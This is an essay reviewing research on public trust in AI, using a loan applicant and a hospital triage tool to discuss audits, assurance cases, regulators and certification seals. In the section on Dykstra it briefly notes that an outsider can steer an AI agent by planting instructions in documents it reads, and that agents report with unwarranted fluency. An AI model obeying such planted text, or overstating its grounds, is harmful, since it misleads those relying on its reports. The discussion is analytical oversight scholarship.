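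To form a belief about the bank's model, Leila would have to know that it exists and be able to judge its data and testing. She would have to do the same for the systems that price her insurance and screen her job applications. Experience won't correct her beliefs, because she sees a single refusal and can't tell whether it was a mistake. To decide whether to accept the risk, she would have to understand it. She may also care whether banks should score people this way at all, which Knowles and Richards think is a different kind of question from whether to rely on a colleague for a task. She also has no action to take, since she can try another bank, but it may use a similar model. Toreini and colleagues allow that people may act as if they trusted something they don't. Knowles and Richards reply that this leaves it unclear why Leila's beliefs matter if the bank scores her whatever she believes.

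One consequence is that distrust puts little pressure on the companies. A shopper who distrusts a gadget doesn't buy it, so the maker loses a sale, but Leila's distrust costs the bank almost nothing. I find no good answer to this problem in trust models built for users.

Knowles and Richards go too far when they say that the general public are not users of AI. They wrote before ChatGPT, and the same person may now consult a chatbot and also be subject to a bank's model. The distinction between users and the public works better for describing a person's position towards a particular system than for dividing people into groups.

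### Trust in systems that few people understand

In *The Consequences of Modernity*, the sociologist Giddens (1990) asks why most people trust money and bodies of expertise such as medicine, which he calls "abstract systems", while knowing little about how they work. He attributes this trust partly to schooling, which presents science as settled and teaches respect for technical knowledge, and partly to people having few alternatives. Someone who dislikes fluoridated water can buy bottled water or move to another district, but hardly anyone gives up piped water altogether. Giddens describes such trust as "a tacit acceptance of circumstances in which other alternatives are largely foreclosed", but denies that it is only reluctant dependence.

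People meet the representatives of an abstract system at what Giddens calls access points, such as a surgery, a courtroom or an aircraft cabin. People know their safety depends on the system, but the representative's manner still affects them. Giddens thinks the calm cheerfulness of cabin crew probably reassures passengers as much as any number of safety statistics. Professionals also keep much of their work out of sight, partly because patients would trust a hospital less if they knew of every mistake made there. A bad experience at an access point can make people cynical, or lead them to abandon the system if they have that option.

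*Facework* (Kroeger, 2017) builds on this to explain how trust in a person becomes trust in a system. Representatives do facework when they use their own discretion but visibly draw on the system's rules and resources. A loan officer who is merely kind gives Leila a reason to trust the officer, but if the officer tells her that the bank must review a refusal on request, and then starts the review, she has seen one of the system's rules applied.

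The rules and resources belong to three structures, which Knowles and Richards also take from Giddens. Signification is the set of shared signs by which people recognise things, such as the white coat that identifies a doctor in a hospital. Legitimation covers norms and the penalties that uphold them. Domination is power over objects or other people. Each can break down. A sign conveys little if everyone reads it differently, a norm loses its authority if nobody enforces it, and a regulator without powers can't stop anything. Trust is also stronger when the system itself limits the powerful, so that others needn't rely on their goodwill.

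In AI, Knowles and Richards found plenty of ethical principles but little about how to apply them, and few regulators able to examine a model. Their examples of conduct that would build or erode public trust look like this when applied to lending:

| Structure | What Leila might ask | Conduct that builds trust | Conduct that erodes trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signification | What counts as fair lending? | Defining fairness in terms of applicants' own concerns | Giving purely technical reasons, or dwelling on experts' inconsistent definitions |
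| Legitimation | What happens to banks that break the rules? | Publicising the withdrawal of a harmful model, or the rigour behind a certificate | Hiding failures, or letting every bank certify itself |
| Domination | Who can stop the model? | Pointing to human control and outside audits | Making grand promises about future AI, or explaining the model's inner workings to the public |

The last entry is surprising because many researchers think explanations increase trust. Knowles and Richards worry that explaining a model to Leila implies checking it is her job. They offer no experiment to support this, and it seems too strong as a general claim. Leila may not care how the model works but care a lot about why it refused her. Telling her that she would have got the loan with smaller debts helps her reapply or object, without requiring her to audit anything. Knowles and Richards do want people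 to be able to challenge AI systems, including in court.

### From the applicant to the regulator

Suppose Leila asks why the bank turned down her loan application, and the loan officer doesn't know. Knowles and Richards don't think the officer has to know, as long as the bank keeps a record of the model that an outside auditor can examine. Existing forms of documentation describe how developers tested a model, its intended use and its training data. Richards helped develop one of these, IBM's FactSheets. Developers have mostly written such records for colleagues and customers. Finance is a partial exception because it already has strong regulators, so lending is a favourable case for the theory.

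Some researchers compare these records to nutrition labels on food. Knowles and Richards doubt that the public could use them that way, and intend them for auditors. An auditor has to reach a legal judgement from the facts in the record, which is difficult. The bank's record might show approval rates of 70 per cent in one district and 50 per cent in another where incomes are the same. Whether this is unlawful discrimination depends on what statistical evidence regulators and courts accept, which the auditor can't determine from the record.

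Knowles and Richards propose agreed standards of evidence and something like case law. Regulators would build a collection of models they had judged trustworthy or untrustworthy, and each new record could cite the closest precedents and explain how its model differs. Experts could write hypothetical cases to start the collection. New rulings would show what facts the records were missing, so the records and the rules would develop together.

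If the auditor finds that the model uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity, the regulator can order the bank to withdraw the model. When the regulator announces the order, other banks learn what the norm is and the public sees that someone enforces it. Discrimination law may already forbid what the bank did, but people seldom go to court over discrimination they can't detect. An auditor can find it by comparing thousands of applications. In the operator model, people learn about a machine's faults by using it, whereas here they depend on the auditor to find them.

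The weak point is that the bank writes the record, so an auditor who reads nothing else is trusting the bank. Knowles and Richards mention only in passing that someone must guarantee the facts. They warn more explicitly that companies may use documentation to whitewash their systems, for instance by turning it into another set of terms and conditions for applicants to accept. They consider companies' own ethics boards useful but insufficient, because the boards remain inside the organisation they are meant to restrain.

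Even if the auditing works, Leila may trust AI in lending, or AI in general, without being able to tell her bank's model from a better one. By Lee and See's standards, this is poor resolution. Knowles and Richards accept it because they think the public doesn't need to trust individual systems. Their view is reasonable if regulators remove every model below an acceptable standard, because any model Leila then encounters will be good enough. If regulators miss many, she has no way to avoid the bad ones.

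### Checks on the checkers

Knowles and Richards want skilled auditors with real authority, but say little about what happens when the auditors are careless or compromised. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, plans for that possibility from the start. Laux draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies can produce trust because they build in distrust. Elections, courts and the separation of powers protect citizens who trust the government, so they needn't assume that any particular minister is honest.

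Laux applies this to the people who oversee AI systems. Some can change a decision before it takes effect, like a loan officer who overrules the bank's model. Others, such as auditors and appeal panels, can only correct it afterwards. Knowles and Richards allow that a lending system could be trustworthy even with a biased model, if staff compensate for the bias. Laux gives reasons to doubt that they will, since staff are prone to both misuse and disuse of the model and may be bored or short of time. Auditors have a different problem because they want the client to hire them again.

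Laux proposes six principles. Justification would require the bank to have evidence that its loan officers catch the model's mistakes. Periodical mandates would make auditors rotate so that none grew too dependent on one bank. Collective decisions would put several people on an appeal panel because a group is harder to corrupt, which is also why courts use juries. Limited competence, in the legal sense of limited powers, would stop any one oversight body from controlling everything and let others of similar ability check it. Justiciability and accountability would give Leila a way to contest the refusal. Transparency would cover the oversight as well as the model, including whether a human was really involved.

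These principles can conflict. Rotation protects auditors from capture but also moves them on just as they are learning how a bank's models work. Groups can cancel out their members' errors, but they can also amplify them. Laux expects the principles to improve overseers' incentives more reliably than their competence. The principles are meant mainly for public bodies, though Laux thinks they may be useful in the private sector.

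Close scrutiny of AI systems need not make the public suspicious, because the people who check the systems are usually not the people who are asked to trust them. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* (Maggetti, 2026) draws on research that distinguishes watchful trust, which comes with vigilant oversight, from blind trust. It also notes that people can rarely opt out of AI in the public sector, and face serious disadvantages if they do. People who can't opt out depend more on others to oversee these systems.

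### Good reasons to distrust a compliant system

Now suppose the bank replaces its model, and the new one passes every audit. Leila still doesn't trust it, because banks have treated people in her neighbourhood badly for decades and auditors raised no objection. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) defend this kind of response in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, arguing that surveillance, discrimination and exclusion can make it rational to distrust an AI system even if it complies with every formal principle, and that such distrust isn't a fault for designers to correct.

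A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can be so. Half of all lending models treat people from Leila's neighbourhood unfairly. Auditors certify 95 per cent of the fair models, but also 60 per cent of the unfair ones, because they have seldom looked at how models treat people there. The probability that a certified model is fair to her is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.60} \approx 0.61$$

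In another neighbourhood, half of the models are also unfair, but auditors let through only 10 per cent of those. A model with the same certificate there has a probability of about 0.90 of being fair, so residents of the two places have good reason to react differently to the certificate. If the new model is fair to Leila, Maggetti's classification would count her distrust as unwarranted, even though it is a sensible response to the evidence she has.

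Amugongo and colleagues would consider this calculation incomplete. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become who they are through their relationships with others, and they treat trust as a moral relationship that can't be reduced to probabilities. On their view, more accurate audits wouldn't be enough, and developers should also work with the affected communities over the long term, let them help define a successful system, and give them the power to question audits. Someone who thinks trust is only a matter of probability could still support much of this, since Leila's neighbours may know about harms that auditors haven't thought to test for. Working this way would be slow, however, and whoever spoke for the neighbourhood would need checks of the kind Laux describes.

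*Humble Machines* (2022) adds that people fear AI will treat them as untrustworthy when they aren't. This is close to Leila's situation, because a credit score is a judgement about whether the bank should trust her. The paper recommends that powerful organisations weigh the harm of distrusting honest people against the risk of trusting dishonest ones. A bank has much less reason to count the good applicants it turned away than to count its bad loans.

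Knowles and Richards wanted auditors to judge AI by the public's ideas of trustworthiness, which assumes that the public has ideas in common. Two years later, both co-wrote *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance* (Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues, 2023), which warned that objective indicators for auditors and regulators could make a privileged group's view of trustworthiness the official one.

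### Enforcement for show

The most serious problem for Knowles and Richards is that visible enforcement may produce trust whether or not it works. Giddens's cabin crew would reassure passengers just as much on a badly maintained aircraft. Laux cites research by Aoki suggesting that people initially trust an AI system more when told that a human is in the loop. This gives companies a reason to advertise human oversight even when it achieves nothing.

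Two imaginary countries each have 1,000 lending models, of which 100 wrongly reject good applicants. The first country's regulator finds and removes 80 of the harmful models, and the second's only 10. Both publicise ten removals, so the public sees the same thing in each country, although harmful models make up about 2 per cent of those still in use in the first and 9 per cent in the second. If the better regulator publicised all 80 removals, people might well conclude that its banks were worse. Trust that depends only on these announcements is unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because it wouldn't change if the regulator got better or worse at finding harmful models.

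*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* describes the Act as infrastructure for trust, which is close to what Knowles and Richards had asked for. But Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, object that the EU treats a system as trustworthy when its risks are acceptable. They are unsure whether the law will create public trust, and they think people's trust may not match how trustworthy the systems are.

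Knowles and Richards have a partial reply. They count a certificate as good facework only if it represents a genuine audit, and they point out that representatives can't draw on rules that don't exist. This makes fake enforcement bad facework by definition, but it doesn't help Leila recognise it. Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024) have a similar problem in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*. They say a trustworthy system must be competent, respond to the morally important facts of a case and provide public evidence of both. Their definition rules out empty display, but the public still has to work out which evidence is good.

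The stronger part of the reply is Knowles and Richards's claim that seeking to earn trust forces an organisation to become more trustworthy. A bank that wants to cite outside audits has to keep records and let auditors in. A court can then demand those records, and critics can hold the bank to any definition of fairness it has published. Pretending to be trustworthy therefore becomes riskier as the bank says more about its safeguards.

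I think this is right where outsiders can access the evidence, but the bank also needs some pressure to seek trust. That pressure has to come from courts, elected politicians and campaigners because, by Knowles and Richards's own argument, it won't come from customers like Leila, who can't refuse to be scored.

Public trust also requires failures to come to light, and in lending many don't. A bank finds out when it has approved a bad loan, but nobody finds out when it has refused someone who would have repaid. To detect these mistakes, the bank could lend to a small random sample of the people its model would reject and let an auditor publish how many repay. If they repay about as often as the applicants the model accepts, the bank is turning away good customers.

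## Assurance divided among many parties

Knowles and Richards rely on auditors to judge AI systems for the public, but an auditor sees only part of what matters. The developer knows how it trained the model, the organisation that uses the model knows what happens to the people it affects, and a regulator knows what the law requires. Assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that a system meets stated requirements, and many writers want to divide it among these parties. Distributed assurance is a family of proposals from engineers, philosophers and policy researchers. They agree that nobody can vouch for a complex system alone, but disagree about who should check what and how much anyone can know about a system that learned its behaviour from data.

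Omar, a hypothetical patient, arrives at an emergency department with vague chest pain. A nurse enters his symptoms, pulse and oxygen level into a machine-learning triage tool that recommends who should see a doctor at once and who can wait. Omar doesn't know about the tool and can't opt out of it. If it ranks him too low and nobody notices, he may die in the waiting room.

### An assurance case for a triage tool

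Engineers in aviation, defence and nuclear power often set out their evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is good enough for a particular use. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, describe a widely used format called Claims, Arguments and Evidence. The case opens with a top claim about the system, followed by an argument for why that claim follows from several sub-claims. Each sub-claim rests on further sub-claims or on evidence, such as test results, design documents or experience in use. Any unsupported claim is an assumption. In some industries, a regulator won't issue a certificate until it accepts the case.

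A short case for the triage tool, with invented numbers, might start from this top claim: of the patients at this hospital who need a doctor at once, the tool causes no more than 1 in 100 to wait. The argument is that an urgent patient waits wrongly only if the tool ranks them too low and the nurse doesn't overrule it. If the tool misses at most 5 per cent of urgent patients and nurses overrule at least 80 per cent of those misses, the share who wait is at most

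$$0.05 \times (1 - 0.80) = 0.01$$

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumptions | Who supplies and who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool ranks at least 95% of urgent patients correctly | It did so for 1,920 of 2,000 past patients | The hospital's patients resemble those in the test, and doctors labelled the old cases correctly | The developer supplies the results; an outside assurer repeats the test on the hospital's own records |
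| Nurses overrule at least 80% of the tool's misses | In a drill with 200 planted errors, they overruled 172 | Real misses are as easy to spot as planted ones | The hospital runs the drill; the assurer observes it |
| The tool in use is the one the assurer tested | Version records and a log of changes | The developer reports every update | The developer and the hospital keep the records; the assurer compares them |
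| The hospital would notice if the tool got worse | A monthly review of patients who deteriorated while waiting | Staff record all such cases | The hospital holds the review; the health regulator inspects it |

The second sub-claim depends on how much the nurses trust the tool. The operators in Lee and See monitored automation less once they trusted it, and nurses who see the tool succeed shift after shift may do the same. If they come to overrule only half of its misses, 2.5 urgent patients in 100 will wait. The top claim is then false, even though the model is as good as before. The developer has little control over this and may never hear about it.

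Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, set a high standard for such cases. They want evidence to establish a useful claim as well as a measured result. The hospital measured how nurses responded to planted errors, but it needs to know how they respond to the tool's real errors. Reviewers should also look for defeaters, which are credible new facts that would overturn the conclusion. The case should record all remaining doubts and show that each poses negligible risk. The triage case doesn't yet meet this standard, because nobody has compared the planted errors with real ones.

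### From claims to certificates

By 2020 more than 80 organisations had published ethical principles for AI, but outsiders had little means of telling whether the organisations followed them. Brundage and colleagues wanted AI developers to make verifiable claims, which they defined as statements that could turn out to be false and whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and argument. "The tool ranks at least 95 per cent of urgent patients correctly" is such a claim, while "we care about patient safety" is too vague to be one.

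The ten recommendations that followed included secure chips, records of how a system was built, and red teams, who attack a system to find its flaws. For outside auditing, Brundage and colleagues asked only for a task force to study how to do it and who should pay, because AI auditing had no established techniques. Since then, outside assessors have begun working inside some leading AI companies.

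A developer can make only true, checkable claims and still have aims that conflict with its users' interests. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) therefore ask about competence and also about alignment, meaning whether an assistant and the company behind it serve the user's interests. Asking about alignment restores purpose, a basis for trust in the operator model that Jacovi and colleagues had left out. Manzini and colleagues look for evidence at three levels: the assistant's design, its developer's practices, and governance by third parties.

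They want assurance at all three levels because each one leaves something out. The triage tool's designers can test it with nurses before release, but they can't foresee every way a busy department will use it. The company can set up internal reviews and publish the results, but it has a product to sell and may have good reasons to keep some details secret. Regulators and auditors can check on the company, but they face what Manzini and colleagues call the "many hands" problem. The tool may run on a general-purpose model from a second company that never anticipated triage, and the tool's maker can't inspect that model. Adding third parties doesn't solve this problem unless one of them can get information from both companies.

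Manzini and colleagues also separate trust from confidence. Confidence resembles Lee and See's institutional trust because it depends on laws and professional norms rather than anyone's motives. On this view, good evidence largely replaces trust in the developer. That describes Omar's position well, since he has no view of the developer. Manzini and colleagues work for Google and Google DeepMind, which develop assistants, but their conclusion that a developer's own safeguards aren't enough doesn't favor their employer.

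*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers a procedure that an assurer could follow at the hospital. The assurer first fills in a matrix of who is responsible for what at each stage of the system's life, then interviews each of those people with prepared questions. The assurer uses a second matrix to compare the answers and documents with good practice, then writes up the result on a standard template, with recommendations. Kim and colleagues, borrowing a distinction from accounting, say that an audit looks mainly at a system's results, usually after release, whereas assurance also examines how people produced those results and tries to help them improve.

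Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, and interviewed six experts about it. The procedure revealed problems specific to each system, and the experts' responses were encouraging. The team acknowledges that this evidence is early. They designed the procedure and ran both trials themselves, so it is unclear how well someone outside the team could use it. They also treat it as widely accepted that better processes cause better outcomes, and don't try to show this themselves.

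A report of this kind would be useful to the hospital, but a buyer comparing six triage tools might want a short signal of quality instead. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that the lack of such a signal holds back the whole market. They compare AI to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones discount every seller's claims. A developer that spends heavily on safety then can't charge more for it. Publishing the details voluntarily may even hurt the developer, because a list of known weaknesses helps competitors and people who want to sue.

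Their remedy is independent certification in tiers, with higher tiers for systems that have evidence of real benefit. They scored ten existing instruments, including the EU AI Act and the main international standard for managing AI, based on their own reading of the documents. They found that none requires such evidence and that only one, a Swiss label, sends a strong signal to buyers. They expect certification to spread as SOC 2 did. This voluntary standard for protecting customers' data became nearly compulsory once large companies refused to buy from suppliers without it.

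Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply to the objection that developers lack the necessary measurements by arguing that leading laboratories already produce most of the evidence and that certifiers need only standardise and verify it. This is convincing for the lowest tier but less so for the higher ones, which depend on evidence of benefit. Papakonstantinou and colleagues themselves found no instrument that calls for such evidence. A tier also hides where a product is weak, as Ferrario's single level of trustworthiness does. A careful reader of the assurance case can see that the whole case depends on how nurses respond to real misses, whereas a silver certificate would give the hospital no reason to look.

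### What an organisation understands

Each of these proposals assumes that when several parties hold parts of the evidence, their arrangement amounts to some kind of understanding. The philosopher John Hardwig examined a similar assumption about science in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He argues that a person can have good reasons to believe something without having the evidence for it, because they have good reasons to believe that someone else has it. One of his examples is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, which needed so many specialities that no author could have checked all of it.

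Hardwig thinks this means that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence, or the community of physicists knows the result but no single member does. He finds the second easier to accept. Using a theory of group agents by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, *Group agency and epistemic dependency* makes the milder claim that we can credit a group with a belief without denying it to its members, who can depend on the group as a source. A nurse could then know that the tool is safe because the hospital has established it.

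Whether the hospital has established the top claim depends on whether the errors in its drill resemble the tool's real misses. Suppose the developer's engineers have found that the tool mostly misses old people with vague symptoms, but the errors planted in the drill mostly involved young people with obvious injuries. Nurses would overrule only 40 per cent of the tool's real misses, because vague symptoms mislead them too. The tool and the nurses together would then miss 0.05 × 0.60, or 3 urgent patients in 100, which is three times what the top claim allows, even though the engineers' report and the hospital's report on the drill are both accurate.

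A single expert who understood the whole case, such as a safety engineer at the hospital, would see at once that the drill tested the wrong errors. Few hospitals have such a person, and a hospital that relies on one loses that understanding when she changes jobs.

More often, several people each understand a part. An engineer at the developer knows which patients the tool misses, and the head nurse knows which patients nurses misjudge. Neither knows that the top claim is false, but they would work it out in a short conversation. Similarly, the physics collaboration's authors had to combine their parts before they could publish a single number.

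In the worst arrangement, both reports sit in a shared folder and nobody has read them together. The hospital has all the information it needs and could produce it for any inspector, but it cannot be said to understand the risk. After a death, an investigator might well find that the hospital "had" the information.

So whether anyone has the job of joining the pieces of the case matters more than how many people hold them. A practical test is to ask the hospital whether its nurses would catch the misses this tool makes, and see if anyone can get an answer within a few days. The report by Brundage and colleagues is a modest example of the difficulty. It has 59 authors, most of whom drafted or revised only the parts they knew about, and it says that being listed as an author doesn't imply agreement with everything in it.

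### Partial understanding with someone responsible for it

In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) assumes that no person or organisation will fully understand a complex software system, and asks what would make partial understanding acceptable. The paper is about computer security and AI agents, but its six conditions also fit the triage tool.

| Condition | What it requires of the triage case |
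|---|---|
| Bounded scope and explicit assumptions | The case says that it covers adults at this hospital, and that it assumes real misses resemble planted ones |
| Inspectable evidence | An assurer can examine the test records without relying on the tool's or the developer's account of them |
| Assigned responsibility | A named person accepts the evidence, and another keeps the assumptions up to date |
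| Visible residual unknowns | The case states that nobody has tested how nurses respond to vague symptoms |
| Actionability | Nurses know how to overrule the tool, and Omar's family can find out how to challenge its ranking |
| Maintenance over time | An update to the tool reopens every sub-claim that relied on the old version |

Even a complete set of documents fails these conditions if nobody can interpret or act on it. An assurance case can meet several of them because it sets out claims, evidence and assumptions, but Dykstra points out that it covers only part of the system and goes out of date. Current practice is weakest at upkeep. In *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust*, Pratt reports hearing from assurers that they do most of their work before a system goes into use.

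Dykstra suggests measuring upkeep through "invalidation latency", the time an organisation takes to notice that its earlier evidence no longer applies. An assurer could install a new version of the triage tool on a test computer and count the days until somebody marks the old results as out of date. This would measure one link between the system and a patient's trust, which Nadia's certificate left unmeasured. The conditions come from argument and worked examples, so it is not yet known whether organisations that meet them have fewer failures. A requirement to record unknowns may also be hard to enforce, because the developer would have to list its own system's weaknesses, which Papakonstantinou and colleagues say firms have reason to avoid.

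Dykstra considers the objection that hospitals have always delegated work to people whose minds they can't inspect, so it is unclear why delegating to software should be worse. He answers that society has safeguards for human delegates that took centuries to build.

Suppose the developer has an AI agent write the report on the tool's misses. If an employee had written it, the hospital could question that employee, who might lose a job or a licence over a false statement. An agent's approval makes nobody responsible for the report unless people have assigned that responsibility. An agent can also produce reports faster than reviewers can read them, and an outsider can steer it by planting instructions in the documents it reads. Employees who are unsure often say so, but Dykstra argues that AI systems write with nearly the same fluency whether or not they have good grounds for their claims.

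Better arrangements could remove some of these differences. The developer can make a named manager answer for the agent's report and hold back releases until reviewers catch up. Future models may also be better at signalling doubt. The danger that outsiders will steer the agent is harder to remove, because an agent that reads no outside material is of little use for this work.

Dykstra's main safeguard is to separate the people and tools that do the work from those that check it. If two checks each miss 20 per cent of serious faults, and do so independently, only 4 per cent get past both. But if the assurer reuses the developer's test records, and the faults escape because those records include few old people, both checks miss the same 20 per cent. The second check then adds expense and a signature but doesn't make anyone safer.

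### A part that nobody understands

The physicists in Hardwig's example each understood their own contribution, but even the triage model's developer can't explain in detail why it ranks one patient above another. Bloomfield and Rushby regard this as a fundamental obstacle. They describe classical assurance as requiring near-complete understanding of how a critical system works inside, which machine learning doesn't allow.

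Testing can't take the place of understanding when failures must be extremely rare. If a system has run for $n$ hours without failing and we know nothing else about it, it has only about a 50 per cent chance of running for another $n$ hours without failing. Airliners need a rate of catastrophic failure no higher than about one in a billion hours. Showing that by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and even a thousand copies running at once would need more than a century.

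Aircraft makers get around this by examining the design. If the examination leaves them 95 per cent confident that the system has no faults, then $n$ hours of testing without a failure make another $10n$ hours without one likely. So 10,000 hours of testing can support confidence in the first 100,000 hours of service, and experience from that service supports confidence in the years that follow. Nobody can examine a learned model's design in this way, so the same test results justify much less confidence in it.

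Their solution is to trust the learned part less and surround it with simpler "guards". The hospital could add a short conventional program that sends anyone with very low oxygen straight to a doctor, whatever the model recommends. Engineers can understand every line of this program, and those patients' safety no longer depends on the model. But Omar's oxygen level is normal. A guard that recognised the danger in his vague pain would have to interpret the nurse's notes, which would probably require machine learning too. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise this problem, which also affects self-driving cars, and recommend layering several different guards, with the simplest as the last defence.

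Others take what Bloomfield and Rushby call the "trustworthiness" perspective and seek assurance for the learned part itself through careful training, testing and built-in restrictions. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum and think both deserve research. They accept that many uses of AI don't need aviation's standards, but find it hard to say which parts of an assurance case to relax for them.

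The triage tool is one of these less demanding uses. To be 95 per cent confident that a model misses fewer than 1 patient in 20, testers need about 59 correct rankings in a row. For 1 in 1,000 they need about 3,000, and for 1 in a million about 3 million. The case claims only 1 in 20 for the model, so ordinary testing can support it, provided that the test cases are a fair sample of the hospital's patients and that the future resembles the past. The objection therefore doesn't rule out assurance for tools like this one, but it does limit assurance for systems whose failures must be far rarer and for which nobody can build a simple guard. Dividing the work among more parties wouldn't help there, because none of them can obtain the missing evidence.

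### Choosing and checking the assurers

Suppose the assurer warns the hospital about old patients with vague symptoms, and the developer's chief scientist insists the warning is mistaken. The hospital's director, who knows little statistics, has to decide whom to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between rival experts and identifies five kinds of evidence for making that choice.

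The director can listen to the two experts argue and notice who has answers to the other's points, even if she can't follow the details. She can ask other specialists what they think of the question or of the two experts, including whether the two are properly qualified. She can ask what each expert stands to gain. She can also look at their records, which Goldman considers potentially the best evidence. Someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse comes when an astronomer predicted it, and the director can likewise check whether the patients the assurer worried about deteriorated.

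Goldman warns against simply counting experts. If ten hospitals endorse the tool only because the first one did, then on his view the other nine add no evidence. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting is often a bad idea but says endorsements of this kind sometimes do add evidence. One reason to side with Coady is that the nine hospitals may have chosen carefully whom to follow, in which case their choice is some evidence that the first hospital is reliable. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, and doubts that weighing rival experts reliably leaves laypeople with better-justified beliefs.

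If the pessimists are right, the director needs someone else to vet assurers for her. Goldman calls knowledge of who the experts are "meta-expertise", and a professional body can supply it through entrance requirements and a public register. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) considers what it would take to make AI assurance a profession like medicine or law, with training or certification, codes of conduct and membership bodies. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* reports that a consortium in Britain plans to write a skills framework for AI assurers in its first year and to develop a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process.

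The most detailed list of requirements is the Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, published in March 2026. The Partnership, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, researchers and civil society groups, wants overseeing bodies to test assurers' competence regularly, keep public registers of members, investigate complaints, protect whistleblowers and publish the outcome when they discipline someone. It suggests that assurers' contracts allow the overseeing body to see client information, since otherwise the body couldn't tell whether an assurer had done the work properly. It also wants funders to support assurers in non-profit organisations. Assurance companies have an interest in the outcome, and one of them, Resaro, says in its *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* that it is releasing the series of papers in collaboration with the Partnership.

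An assurer's competence is easier to establish than its independence. An examination can show that an assurer understands statistics, but it doesn't address Laux's worry that auditors want their clients to hire them again. Brundage and colleagues hoped that reputation would keep auditors honest, and also described a scheme in which a government sets the required outcomes and private bodies compete to design and carry out the oversight. Competition could make auditors more lenient if developers can choose among them. In American aviation, assurers are even closer to the companies they assess, because some of a manufacturer's own engineers check its products for the regulator. They do so because they know the products best. Bloomfield and Rushby support this arrangement but concede that it is open to regulatory capture.

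A professional body also needs someone to check it, but the chain of checks can end if the later ones are of a different kind. Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose periodic reviews of how consistent certifiers are with one another. A regulator could also send the same triage tool, with a known fault, to five assurers and publish how many found the fault. The hospital's director could understand that result without any expertise, much as she could see that an eclipse came on time without knowing astronomy.

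### Audit as ritual

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, doubted that more checking leads to more control. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he described how audit spread through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s, into hospitals, schools and universities. As it spread, auditors increasingly examined an organisation's own systems of control and spent less time on the work itself. Organisations responded by making themselves easy to audit. Power argued that the result could be a ritual that reassures everyone but reveals little about the quality of the work. He also argued that a failed audit usually leads to calls for more auditing.

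The triage case is vulnerable to this. Its fourth sub-claim, that the hospital would notice if the tool got worse, rests on a monthly review. An inspector can confirm from the minutes that twelve reviews took place last year, that the right people attended and that they signed a form each time. All this could be true of a committee that has never identified a miss. Dividing assurance among several parties may increase the danger, because each party can point to the others' signatures. Dykstra uses Power's word, "ritual", for oversight by human supervisors who lack the information or the authority to intervene.

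Evidence on AI audits gives the objection some support. Kim and colleagues conclude from earlier research that these audits rarely succeed in holding organisations to account, partly because auditors concentrate on a model's outputs and overlook the organisation around it. They therefore examine processes as well. Power's argument suggests that this could make things worse, because an organisation can stage a process for a visitor. Papakonstantinou and colleagues instead ask for evidence of outcomes, which is harder to stage but slow to arrive.

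One defence is to use checks that the organisation could visibly fail. An inspector could secretly add to the monthly review the records of ten patients whom the tool is known to have missed, then count how many the committee finds. A count of nine rather than none would show that the committee is doing its job, regardless of how its minutes look. Power would probably reply that hospitals will learn to prepare for planted records too. They may, but a committee that gets better at finding planted misses will likely get better at finding real ones, as long as the inspector keeps choosing realistic cases.

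These checks achieve nothing if nobody acts on them. The hospital might learn that the true figure is 3 urgent patients in 100 and keep using the tool because it has too few nurses to work without it. To prevent this, the case could state in advance what figure would require suspending the tool and who has the authority to do so, and the assurer could publish how often bad findings have led to changes.

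## Experiments on certification seals

The hospital's director could ask to see the whole assurance case for the triage tool, but most people who depend on an AI system see at most a certification seal or label. It shows publicly that an assurer has found the system to meet a standard, without giving the reasoning. Several experiments have tested whether seals change how much people trust a system, and the results range from no effect to very large gains.

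### A certified robo-adviser and a proven one

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could invest any part of it through an online bank. Three groups were offered FinBot, an AI system that would choose and manage the investments. The first group learned nothing about any checks on FinBot. The second saw a certificate from TÜV, a German inspection body well known for testing cars. The third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that FinBot worked correctly. A fourth group was offered a certified human adviser instead.

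Formal verification provides stronger evidence than testing, because testers can try only a limited number of cases. A program called a solver takes the AI system and a property written in logic, for instance that every client who dislikes risk gets a low-risk portfolio. It then either proves that the property holds for every possible input or finds a case in which it fails. The guarantee covers only that property, so FinBot could match every portfolio to the client's appetite for risk and still lose money.

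Participants decided how much to hand over and rated their trust in the adviser from 1 to 5.

| Adviser | Average trust | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, proven | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

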